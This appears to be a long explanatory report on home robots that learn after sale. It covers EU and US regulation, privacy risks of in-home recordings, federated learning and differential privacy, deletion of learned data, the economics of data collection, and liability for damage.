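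Failure rates can change for reasons unrelated to the robot. For example, failures may rise everywhere at Christmas because families use more dishes. If engineers leave a random group of homes on the previous version for a few weeks, they can see whether the new policy is responsible. When each robot learns separately, engineers have no such comparison group unless some of the robots stop learning.

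### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has the most detailed rules on machines that change after sale. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the Machinery Directive. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it. The term seems to cover a robot that retrains itself at home, but it isn't clear whether it covers a policy that stays fixed between releases.

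For such machines, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from intended changes in their behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Practising one pull on one rack could meet these conditions. Open-ended, curiosity-driven exploration would be hard to fit within them, because the manufacturer has to define the task in advance.

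The regulation also deals with records and safety functions:

- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software.
- A log must cover interventions and the versions of safety software installed after sale, for five years after each installation.
- Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data on their safety decisions, which the manufacturer has to keep available for one year.
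- Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules, even during learning, if this could create a hazard.

The five-year log covers safety software, which may not include the policy that loads the dishes. A manufacturer should still log every policy version, partly because it may need the records in a product liability case.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess the conformity of six categories of product, including self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. A learned person detector that stops the arm could fall into that category, which is another reason to keep the basic force and speed limits in simple, fixed software.

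In its *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), CEMA asks for a postponement. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the request would delay the requirements for the version log and for protecting software against tampering until 11 December 2027. The EU's main AI amendments of July 2026 contain no such delay, so manufacturers should plan for January.

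It is unclear whether any of this applies to a home robot. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directive, and a robot with Wi-Fi normally falls under the radio directive. A robot that loads a family's dishwasher could well be a household appliance, but the regulation doesn't define the term, and a humanoid that also carries boxes in a small business is harder to classify. The manufacturer should get legal advice on this before designing the robot's records and safety systems.

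### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on systems that continue to learn after sale, and both apply only to AI that the law classifies as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but this doesn't include changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment.

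Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to that regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from Germany's commission on occupational safety standards, describes this change as contentious and introduced at short notice.

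The Commission has to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't have to reflect Article 43. However, the Machinery Regulation already defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates or increases a risk requiring certain new protective measures. A planned and tested range of adapters would therefore probably not count as a substantial modification under either law.

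If the robot is a household appliance outside the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act could still apply through the radio directive. But a product counts as high-risk by this route only if risks to health or safety mean it needs an outside assessment. The 2026 amendments clarify that an assessment needed only for radio interference does not count. A robot that learns in people's homes could therefore be exempt from both laws' specific rules on learning, while an industrial robot with the same software has to follow them.

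The AI Act's high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028 for systems to which the Act applies directly through product law. Models on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that releases a new policy every month would have to decide each time whether it had made such a change.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a more practical model. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed medical device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device's application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. It can also include local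 changes that differ between devices, for example to suit the patients of one hospital.

This doesn't apply to a robot that loads dishwashers, but its manufacturer could write the same kind of plan for the stiff rack. The figures here are hypothetical:

- **Planned change:** an adapter for the lower-rack pull only, which may move the hand up to 2 cm from its usual path and may not raise the force limit.
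- **Protocol:** at most 30 practice pulls on an empty rack, then 20 test pulls, of which at least 19 must succeed, and a replay test on other chores. If any test fails, the robot returns to its factory weights.
- **Impact:** possible damage to the runners, trapped fingers and noise, with the safeguard against each.

An investigator can use such a plan to find out who approved the adapter and on what conditions. A medical company has to convince the FDA that its limits and tests are good enough. Unless the law requires an outside assessment, a home-robot company would approve its own plan, so it should pay an independent laboratory to review the plan and try to break the limits.

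## Handling recordings made in the home

Engineers need camera images from the moment of an accident to trace its cause, but a camera pointed at a dishwasher also films the family. If each load takes ten minutes, the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots records almost 1,700 hours of kitchen video a day. Some of it will show children at breakfast, medicine on the worktop or a letter from the bank. How the robots learn largely determines where these recordings go.

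| | What leaves the home | Who can see it | How long the recordings last | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-level offline learning | Recordings of ordinary work | Labellers, reviewers and engineers | Until the manufacturer deletes them, which may take years because each round of training reuses old data | Traces of many homes, in the shared policy |
| Fleet online loop | Whole attempts, often within a minute | The same people, but training may use a recording before anyone has checked it | As above | Traces of many homes, added continually |
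| On-device exploration | Nothing, if every part runs on the robot | The household and anyone who gains access to the robot | Until the owner or the software erases them | Traces of one home, in its own adapter |
| Federated learning | Changes to the weights | Whoever runs the central server | On the robot, until it has trained on them | Traces of many homes, in the shared policy |

Even with light human review, reviewers see recordings from nearly every family. If they watch a random 200 of the fleet's 10,000 daily loads, they see each kitchen about seven times a year on average.

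### Is learning on the robot private?

A clear advantage of on-device learning is that a company can't leak recordings it never received. But "on-device" may describe only part of the system. The robot in the FIND experiments practised locally but sent photographs to OpenAI's servers to check whether it had succeeded. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* recommends the vacuum maker Matic for processing data on the robot, but notes that data can still travel through the cloud when the owner uses the app away from home.

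What the robot learns can also reveal private details about the household. Its memory might contain the line "run the dishwasher after 10 on Tuesdays, when Anna works nights", from which a burglar could learn when she is out. An adapter is harder to read, but someone with a copy can run it on pictures of different kitchens and see where it works unusually well, which may suggest where it was trained. An adapter for one rack reveals little, but a whole policy retrained on months of family life could reveal much more. Buyers of used robots, repair technicians and thieves could get hold of this information, so the robot should encrypt it and offer a reliable way to erase it.

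Exploration adds a privacy problem because it can lead the robot to look in places its task doesn't require. Under the 1/√n novelty bonus, the robot earns about 0.03 for viewing a kitchen it has seen 1,000 times, but 1 for a bedroom or the inside of a bathroom cabinet it has seen once. The formula contains no term for privacy, so the manufacturer has to restrict practice to named objects and rooms. For example, a robot that only practises pulling the lower rack doesn't need to open a cabinet.

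### How recordings and live images have escaped

iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, provides the best-documented case. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) follows up the magazine's investigation of December 2022. iRobot had collected images in the homes of employees and paid testers and shared them with labelling companies, including Scale AI. In a 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labelled some of these images and posted at least 15 of them in social media groups. One showed a minor and another a woman on the toilet.

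iRobot replied that none of the images came from customers and that all the participants had signed consent agreements. But the agreements that testers showed the magazine never explicitly said that other people would look at their images. One tester had expected some human review but was surprised by how much there was. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI, and said it had notified the people in the 15 images. Other testers who contacted the magazine said they had heard nothing.

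Customers' robots have also supplied training data. The OECD's *Ecovacs Accused of Privacy Violations with AI-Enabled Vacuums* (2024), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records allegations that Ecovacs collected images and audio from homes to train AI without clear consent. *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, reports that if an owner gives permission, employees of Ecovacs's affiliates in China look at images of objects the company's AI can't recognise.

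Other breaches were unrelated to training. Fortune (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer who wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, found that DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live camera feeds, turn on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the fault instead of exploiting it. According to Engadget, DJI said it fixed the problem with two updates on 10 February.

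Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* describes a similar weakness in SharkNinja's vacuums. An attacker who physically extracted a certificate from one machine could use it to reach others through the cloud. The researcher who found the flaw saw more than 1.5 million Shark devices in one cloud region within 24 hours, and about 673,000 responded in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands, though he had not shown that all of them were exploitable. He told SharkNinja in March 2026, but the company had released no fix when the article appeared.

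Training only on the robot would have prevented the iRobot leak, but it would not have protected DJI's customers, because the weakness was in the connection that lets owners control their vacuums remotely. A robot that never uploads a recording still has this weakness if its owner can watch through its cameras from work. The danger is greater when the robot has arms, since an intruder could open drawers as well as look around. A manufacturer therefore has to secure the live connection whichever way its robots learn.

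### Uploading less

The simplest compromise is to upload only failures. If 10% of loads fail, the hypothetical fleet sends 1,000 recordings a day instead of 10,000. But recordings of failed loads are more likely to show people in the home than recordings of uneventful ones, because failures often involve a child getting in the way or the owner stepping in.

Uploading only failures can also mislead the engineers. In the earlier log of 10,000 pulls, grip A failed 990 times and grip B three times. Engineers who saw only those recordings might conclude that A was 330 times worse, although its failure rate was 10% and B's was 3%. Each robot should therefore report how often it used each grip, which requires no images. A learning method such as RECAP also needs recordings of successful attempts, so the manufacturer would have to ask some families for them or make them in test homes.

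Redaction on the robot removes sensitive parts of a recording before upload, usually by blurring people. Ecovacs says its vacuums blur areas where they detect the shape of a human body. If the detector misses 1% of the images that contain a person, a recording with 300 such images will include three unblurred ones on average, and one may be enough to recognise someone. Blurring people also does not hide their voices, their post or the layout of their home. Even data without images can be revealing. Engadget notes that, under iRobot's privacy policy, connected models may send room names, detected objects and details of the Wi-Fi network.

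Redaction also makes safety training harder. If the robot blurs every child, the manufacturer can't use the recordings to train a person detector to recognize a child reaching into a dishwasher. It would have to get such images from families who knowingly agree to provide them, or stage them with actors.

Automatic labelling can reduce the number of people who see a recording. *ForgeVLA* (2026) proposes a way to use robot logs that lack written instructions. Software on each robot picks the missing instruction from a fixed list, so no labeller has to watch the video. But if the family's request isn't on the list, the robot will label the recording with the wrong instruction.

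### Sending weight changes instead of recordings

In federated learning, the recordings stay on the robot and training comes to them:

1. The server sends every robot the current shared weights.
2. Each robot trains on its own recordings.
3. Each robot sends back the changes to its weights.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to robots with more data, and the cycle repeats.

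Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared federated fine-tuning with ordinary central training in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*. In simulation, they divided 40 tasks among eight sites. On real, low-cost arms, they used demonstrations at two or three sites, each with different ways of stacking coloured cubes.

| Model and setting | Central training | Federated training |
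|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 96.75% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA, simulation | 90.0% | 75.25% |
| π0.5, real arms at two sites | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| π0.5, real arms at three sites | 67.8% | 43.3% |

In simulation, federated training lowered π0.5's success rate by half a percentage point, or two of 400 trials, which is a negligible difference. The drop was much larger for SmolVLA, which was pretrained on roughly 100 hours of robot data, compared with over 10,000 hours for π0.5. A weakly pretrained model has to change a lot to learn each site's tasks, so the sites' versions become very different and their average doesn't work well for any site.

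The losses of 16 and 24 percentage points on real arms matter more for a home robot, and with 120 and 180 trials per model, they are unlikely to be due to chance. Duan and colleagues think the main cause was differences in the arms' calibration and their operators' habits. All the arms were the same model, yet the recorded wrist positions at two of the sites were about 102 degrees apart. The federated policy usually reached the right cube but couldn't grip it firmly or place it precisely. A manufacturer that calibrates all its robots in one factory should see smaller differences, although joints wear at different rates. Nobody has yet run this comparison across thousands of homes.

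Federated learning also needs bandwidth and computing power. A full set of changes to π0.5 takes up 7.24 gigabytes, which would take 48 minutes to upload at 20 megabits per second. The experiments ran for about 100 rounds. When the sites trained only adapters, the upload shrank to 0.24 gigabytes, which would take about a minute and a half. π0.5's success in simulation was the same after 100 rounds, although training progressed more slowly at first. For the two weaker models, training only adapters reduced success by 4 and 20 points. The robot also has to do the training itself, probably while it charges.

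Each site can share part of the model and keep the rest local. When Duan and colleagues tested each site's version on its own tasks, this approach raised SmolVLA's success rate from 75.25% to 85.75%. But the shared part alone scored zero in every configuration they evaluated, so a manufacturer would have no complete policy to test before release.

Federated learning makes central review harder because the recordings stay in the home. If a robot starts dropping mugs under a new policy, engineers can't watch the recordings used to train it. They can only test the policy in their own kitchens or ask families for permission to see the recordings.

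### What weight changes can reveal

Weight changes come from the recordings, so they can carry information about them. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results together and then adds a constant. After one basic training step on a single image,

change in weight = change in constant × input

If the constant changed by 0.02 and a weight by 0.01, the input was 0.5. Repeating this division for every weight recovers the whole input. In practice a robot trains for many steps on many images (Duan and colleagues used 250 steps per round), so the changes mix together and exact reconstruction becomes much harder. An attacker may still be able to test whether a particular picture was in the training data, or infer that a home contains a wheelchair or a baby's bottle.

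*RoboFL* (2026), a study of federated learning for robot arms, acknowledges that updates may leak information to an attacker and claims no formal privacy guarantee. One partial remedy is secure aggregation. Each robot adds random numbers to its update, and these cancel out when the updates are summed, so the server can recover only the total. But because the server can't inspect any one robot's update, it is harder to find a robot that is sending faulty or malicious updates.

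### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one home from the finished policy. It requires the training procedure to include randomness. Let D be the fleet's data and D′ the same data without one home. The procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one home can alter the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

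Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain home's recordings were in the training data. If the policy was trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0, studying it can raise that estimate to at most e/(1 + e), or 73%. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, and with ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is almost no guarantee. A company that advertises differential privacy should publish its ε and say whether the guarantee covers a whole home or a single recording.

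Simple statistics lose little accuracy. The manufacturer can publish the number of homes with stiff racks at ε = 1 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 homes. The true number in this fleet is 50, so the published number will still be close to that.

Training is much harder. If the size of a home's set of weight changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds C, the server scales the set down to C. It then adds noise to the total across homes, and a standard deviation of 5C in each weight is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000 in a single round. With 120 million weights, as in the smaller π0.5 upload, the noise has a size of about 55,000C. The changes from 10,000 homes add up to at most 10,000C, even if they all point the same way. The noise points in a random direction, so some useful learning may survive, but each further round uses up more of the privacy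 allowance.

Differential privacy limits learning most when a problem is rare. If only one home has a certain rack, differential privacy prevents the shared policy from depending much on that home, so the policy can't reliably learn how to open the rack. If 50 homes have the same rack, the guarantee allows the policy to learn from them as a group, but the noise added for privacy may still hide their contribution.

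*FedVLA* (2025) noted that most privacy techniques were designed for a single kind of data and that researchers had rarely studied them for robots. Duan and colleagues did not add differential privacy to their training, so their results don't show how much it would reduce accuracy. A manufacturer would have to measure the loss on its own robots.

### Deleting what a policy has learned

Deleting a recording at an owner's request does not remove its effect on the robot, though the owner may assume it does. Training on the recording changed the policy's weights, and those changes remain after the file is deleted. Subtracting them would not undo the recording's effect either, because every later change to the weights depended on the earlier ones. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), the technology lawyer Kathleen McGee calls it "virtually impossible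 to completely unwind" a model's training on someone's data.

The reliable way to remove a recording's influence from a policy is to retrain without it. Researchers are developing faster methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these have removed everything. Batch retraining makes it practical to leave the recording out if each round starts from the same pretrained model, as it did in the RECAP experiments. If the manufacturer deletes a recording today, next month's policy is trained without it, unless the recording was in the pretraining data. An online loop keeps updating its previous weights, so the recording's influence may remain until the company restarts training from an earlier point.

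Data from a home is easiest to delete when the robot learns on-device. If the shared policy never trained on that data, erasing the adapter removes everything the robot learned in the home that was stored in its weights. The owner can also delete the household memory line by line.

Deleting recordings can conflict with rollback and accident investigation. A manufacturer that keeps old policies for rollback also keeps whatever those policies learned from recordings it has since deleted. Engineers also can't replay an accident once its images are gone. The robot could store the last 30 days of recordings, encrypted, and upload a short stretch only after an accident and with the owner's agreement. The version log can be kept much longer because it doesn't need video.

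### What 1X promises NEO's owners

NEO has two wide-angle cameras and four microphones, according to 1X, so it captures much more of a room than the object it is holding. In the FAQ that TechRadar quotes, 1X says it uses data from NEO's work to improve the robot's capabilities and safety, but doesn't sell the data or build a profile of the owner. Owners can opt out of having their data used to improve the robot.

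Opting out of training may stop 1X from reusing video from remote sessions, but the operator still has to see the home to do the chore. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says the 1X employee both sees and hears through the robot. The owner can set the hours when operators may take control, and according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), rings on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active.

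Unpublished also says that 1X can blur people so that the operator doesn't see them. According to another account, 1X makes a narrower promise to blur the faces of anyone who doesn't want to appear. Owners can also set no-go zones, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that the robot may not enter under remote control. A buyer should ask whether the zones also apply when NEO works on its own, and whether its cameras can still see into them through an open door.

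1X's published legal documents don't specify how long the company keeps recordings made in the home or who labels them. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated that October, deals mainly with website visitors and job applicants. The policy doesn't list recordings from a robot's cameras or microphones among the data collected, and it gives no fixed retention period. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) refer customers to this policy, and 1X presents the terms of sale only at purchase. The deposit remains refundable for 14 days after 1X invites a customer to buy, which gives the customer time to ask about retention and labeling.

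### People who never agreed

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that people who buy NEO accept a "social contract" under which the company gets their data, but their guests haven't agreed to this by visiting. In MIT Technology Review, Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project made the same objection to iRobot's agreements, which had one person confirm consent for everyone in the home even though the robot put all of them at risk.

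Guests can't object to recording they don't know about, so the robot needs at least a visible light that stays on whenever it stores or transmits images, not only during remote sessions. The owner also needs an easy way to pause recording for an evening, and the robot should still be able to load the dishwasher while recording is paused.

Young children can't give meaningful consent, and parents can't easily judge how a recording might be used in ten years. iRobot's agreement encouraged testers to keep children out of any space where the robot was operating. That is hardly practical for a robot that works in the family kitchen every day. The safer default is to exclude recordings with children from training unless a parent has agreed to a specific use.

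Cleaners, carers and nannies are in a weaker position than guests, because they could lose their jobs for refusing to be filmed. The employer could also use the recordings to check when they arrived or how long they rested. A manufacturer that trains on videos of people doing chores might use a cleaner's work to teach the robot that replaces her. The manufacturer should ask the worker directly for permission, and the robot should work equally well if she refuses.

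### Data protection rules

China has proposed the rules most specific to such robots. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is seeking comments on a mandatory national standard for humanoid robots. It would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data and deletion within set time limits. All data on a scrapped robot would have to be irreversibly erased. If the robot had learned at home, a cautious manufacturer would erase its adapters as well as its recordings. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) says the consultation ends on 9 December and the rules are not yet in force, so they may still change.

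The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any recording from which someone could be identified, although the EU has no privacy law specifically for home robots. A manufacturer that collects such recordings needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell people how it will use them. It may collect only the recordings it needs for a stated purpose and keep them no longer than necessary. It must assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high, as they probably are with cameras and microphones in thousands of homes. People can ask for their data to be deleted in many circumstances, and guests and cleaners have these rights as well as the owner.

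The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do purely for personal or household purposes. A family may therefore be exempt if its robot learns from recordings that never leave the home. The manufacturer can't rely on the same exemption once it receives the recordings. Changes to the model's weights also call for legal advice, because they may count as personal data if someone could trace them to a household.

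The United States has no comparable general federal law. TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025, and some states have stricter rules for particular kinds of data. Illinois regulates biometric information such as face scans, and Sony's robot dog Aibo, which recognises family members' faces, couldn't be sold there. McGee advises AI developers to follow the strictest rules that apply to them. This advice is especially relevant to a shared policy, because the manufacturer can't easily separate recordings from different states once it has used them to train the same weights.

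## Weighing what the manufacturer gains and risks

A manufacturer and its customers value the same recording differently. One family's video of a stiff rack may help the company improve 10,000 robots and sell more of them, but only that family has a camera running in its kitchen. With on-device exploration, the robot can learn to open that family's rack, but the manufacturer then has to support a robot that its staff don't fully understand. The company may therefore collect more recordings than families would choose to give, and allow less practice at home than some of them would like.

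### Who gains and who pays

| | Fleet-level offline learning | On-device exploration | Who gains or pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | One fix reaches every robot | A fix stays in one home unless the manufacturer collects it | All owners gain from a shared fix, one family from a local fix |
| Data that competitors lack | Grows with every robot sold | Little, if recordings stay in the home | The manufacturer gains; families give up privacy |
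| Support | Staff deal with one policy | Staff deal with robots that behave differently | The manufacturer pays, and owners wait for help |
| Computing | Large data centres | A more powerful computer in each robot | The manufacturer pays first, then buyers through the price |
| Recalls | A faulty release can affect the whole fleet, but the manufacturer can withdraw it remotely | Faults are scattered and harder to find | The manufacturer pays for the repair; families live with the fault |
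| Reputation | At risk from leaked recordings and bad releases | At risk from accidents during practice | The manufacturer |
| Subscription income | Regular releases give owners a reason to keep paying | A robot that improves by itself weakens that reason | The manufacturer gains; owners pay |

How customers pay affects how hard the company tries to keep them happy. 1X offers NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month, so a subscriber has paid the purchase price after about 40 months. Disappointed subscribers can cancel, but once a customer has bought a robot, the company's main reasons to keep improving it are reputation and future sales.

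Neither kind of customer has much influence if their problem is rare. Suppose a central fix for the stiff rack would cost $100,000 and stop five of the 50 affected families from cancelling. At NEO's price, those five subscriptions bring in about $30,000 a year, so the manufacturer probably wouldn't pay for the fix. The families would then have a much stronger interest than the company in letting their robots practise.

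Central training also has high fixed costs, which favour sharing one policy among as many robots as possible. Figure has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing capacity from the cloud company Nscale. Spread over 10,000 robots, that would be $350,000 each, but over a million robots it would be $3,500. A manufacturer that uses on-device exploration still has to pay for pretraining, because a robot needs a good policy before it can practise usefully.

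Robot hardware is getting cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that the average cost of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 to 166,400 yuan. As hardware becomes easier to buy, data that competitors lack becomes a more important advantage.

### What 1X and Figure claim about their data

1X makes the most direct case for recording customers. The technology website Boxmining quotes Børnich as saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." He also told NVIDIA's AI Podcast that robots "have to live and learn among us" to behave well, for example by being careful around a pet.

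This argument is about customers as a group, and any one family can refuse to share its data. According to SMARTmania, 1X promises that NEO works without data sharing, although the robot sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers to complete a task. 1X says it doesn't store that data. If one family in 10,000 opts out, the company loses almost nothing, but if all 10,000 do, it loses the data that Børnich says it needs.

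In January 1X announced that its world model lets NEO "collect its own data and master new capabilities autonomously". The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026) attributes this claim to the company and reports no independent test. If the claim were true, 1X would need fewer paid operators to generate training data. The demonstrations show NEO attempting tasks that 1X describes as new, but they don't show it improving with practice.

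Figure gets access to homes through its partner Brookfield, an asset manager with more than 100,000 residential units. Figure records first-person video of people doing ordinary activities in Brookfield homes. Its *Project Go-Big* reports that after training on such video alone, a robot could find its way through cluttered rooms to a named place, such as the kitchen table.

Figure gives no success rate for this, and a robot can learn a route from video much more easily than how hard to pull a rack. The 100,000 units are Brookfield's property holdings, not the number of homes in the dataset. Figure discloses that Brookfield has invested in it, so the landlord gains if the recordings make the robots successful. Tenants may not share in that gain, and they may find it harder to refuse their landlord than a robot company.

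### Buying household data instead

A manufacturer can also pay people who don't own its robots for data. The start-up Sunday collects data from people who wear special gloves while doing chores. Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* describes a larger market in video from head-mounted cameras. One supplier, Micro1, has about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries, who together send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Workers in this market earn $5 to $20 an hour. The founder of another supplier, Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage it receives is usable.

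These wages give a rough idea of what a customer's recordings are worth. The hypothetical fleet films about five hours of dishwasher loading per home each month. Five usable hours of human video would cost $25 to $100 in wages, or $50 to $200 if the buyer has to discard half the footage. If human video works just as well for a particular chore, a manufacturer has little reason to value a family's recordings at more than that.

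Figure's *Introducing Index* describes the company's video collection app, which had more than 44,000 weekly users when Figure announced it. They were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, about 26 times as much as the hypothetical fleet's dishwasher video. Figure had paid contributors $15 million. Paying for video also attracts cheats, so the company audits samples from individual users for deliberate attempts to get around its quality filters.

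Some companies offer services in exchange for recordings. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that HUMXN offers free repairs and carpet cleaning to homeowners who let a worker record the job with wearable equipment. Figure's app similarly lets people book a contributor to do their chores. A family that accepts has a camera in its home for one visit, whereas a robot may record for years.

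The best evidence that bought video works comes from Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes. Figure trained two policies on identical task data, one starting from random weights and the other from a model pretrained on Index (Infobae, *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama*, 2026). Evaluators scored the attempts without knowing which policy was running, and any safety intervention counted as a failure. The 56% success rate represents 237 of 420 attempts (Леви, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, Kommersant).

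That is a large effect from a well-designed comparison, although Figure ran it itself. The result matters for customers' privacy because the previous model, Helix 02, depended on data from the places where the robot would work. But the comparison was between pretraining on human video and no pretraining, so it doesn't show whether human video is as good as recordings from robots.

Recordings from robots in homes seem to improve performance. When Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 without data from stationary robots in many other homes, its success rate on familiar tests fell from 83% to 57%. On tests outside the training data, the share of instructions it followed fell from 94% to 33%. But a manufacturer can collect such data without recording its customers by placing robots in rented homes or volunteers' homes.

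The only data a manufacturer can't buy is a record of how its own policy fails after release. Customers' logs are therefore most valuable for finding faults and much less necessary for teaching common chores. A manufacturer that says it needs continuous recordings from every home should explain why purchased data and a sample of failures wouldn't be enough.

### Who pays when a learning robot causes damage

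The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It treats software as a product. The rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a start date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved one day earlier to correct an error in the original text. The old directive still applies to earlier products.

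A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several provisions are especially important for a robot that changes after sale:

- **Continued learning:** Courts must consider how an ability to keep learning affects the product's safety. An explanatory recital adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.
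- **Faults that appear later:** A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates, or from a missing update that was necessary for safety. It keeps control for as long as it is able to send updates.
- **Permission from the owner:** A contract can't exclude this liability, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. The manufacturer therefore can't shift the risk by asking the owner to approve each practice session, though a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault.
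- **Time limit:** Claims normally expire after ten years. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, even if it results from continuous learning.

The directive covers injuries, broken plates and a damaged dishwasher, but not damage to the robot itself. It doesn't impose liability for privacy breaches, so families have to rely on data protection law for those.

The United States has no equivalent national code. Product liability is mostly state law, and an injured person can usually sue over a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. In many states, a person claiming unsafe design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. For an exploring robot, the alternative could be to freeze its policy or to let it practice only on an empty rack. American courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product, but that matters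 less when the software comes inside a robot.

### Does liability discourage exploration or updates?

Liability gives a manufacturer a clear reason to avoid exploration. The company may have to pay if a trial injures someone, but it earns nothing directly when practice spares a family dozens of failed pulls. The EU's recital on unexpected behaviour strengthens that reason.

The amounts may still be too small to deter a company. In the earlier example where every robot explored daily, the fleet caused 73 injuries a year. At a hypothetical average of $20,000 per claim, compensation would cost $146 per robot each year, or about 2% of the subscription at NEO's price. One permanent injury could cost far more, and bad publicity might cost even more than that. But a company that considered only average compensation could accept an injury rate that most families would not.

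A manufacturer might also hesitate to release updates, because a shared fault can lead to many claims at once. Under another European Union recital, a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital is about especially high-risk products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and it's unclear whether courts would extend it to home robots that run the same policy.

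Refusing to update is also risky, since the manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide a safety update. In the EU, releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. US federal courts similarly don't accept a later safety fix as proof of an earlier defect. Liability should therefore encourage prompt safety fixes but make companies more careful about adding new abilities.

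The strongest effect may be on record-keeping. In the EU, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but proving it is excessively difficult, for example because machine learning is complex. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but it would have little evidence to offer without a record of what the robot did.

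Records can also help the claimant. If the logs contain 200 near misses before an accident, the claimant will want to show them to the judge. A company that records less has less to disclose, but it also has less evidence for its own defence, and in the EU a court will presume a defect if a log required by law is missing. Good records therefore usually favour a careful manufacturer. Central retraining makes them easier to keep, though a robot that learns at home could also store a signed log of its changes.

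### When logging pays the manufacturer but not every family

Liability for accidents doesn't settle how much a manufacturer should record. A hypothetical example shows how its interests can differ from those of its customers. Suppose the 10,000 families fall into three groups, and sharing recordings costs each family the following amount of privacy, expressed in money:

- 7,000 relaxed families: $5 a month
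- 2,000 cautious families: $30 a month
- 1,000 very private families: $100 a month

Every family receives the improved policy whether or not it shares its recordings. The improvements are worth $20 a month to each family if everyone shares, or $18 if only the relaxed families do. Each home's recordings bring the manufacturer $25 a month through lower support costs and higher sales, and cost $5 to store and label.

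The table compares compulsory logging with an opt-in scheme that gives families a $10 monthly discount for sharing their data. Only the relaxed families accept, because the others value the privacy they would lose at more than $10 a month. The figures are monthly totals relative to no logging.

| | Compulsory logging | Opt-in with a $10 discount |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed families | +$105,000 | +$161,000 |
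| Cautious families | −$20,000 | +$36,000 |
| Very private families | −$80,000 | +$18,000 |
| Manufacturer | +$200,000 | +$70,000 |
| Total | +$205,000 | +$285,000 |

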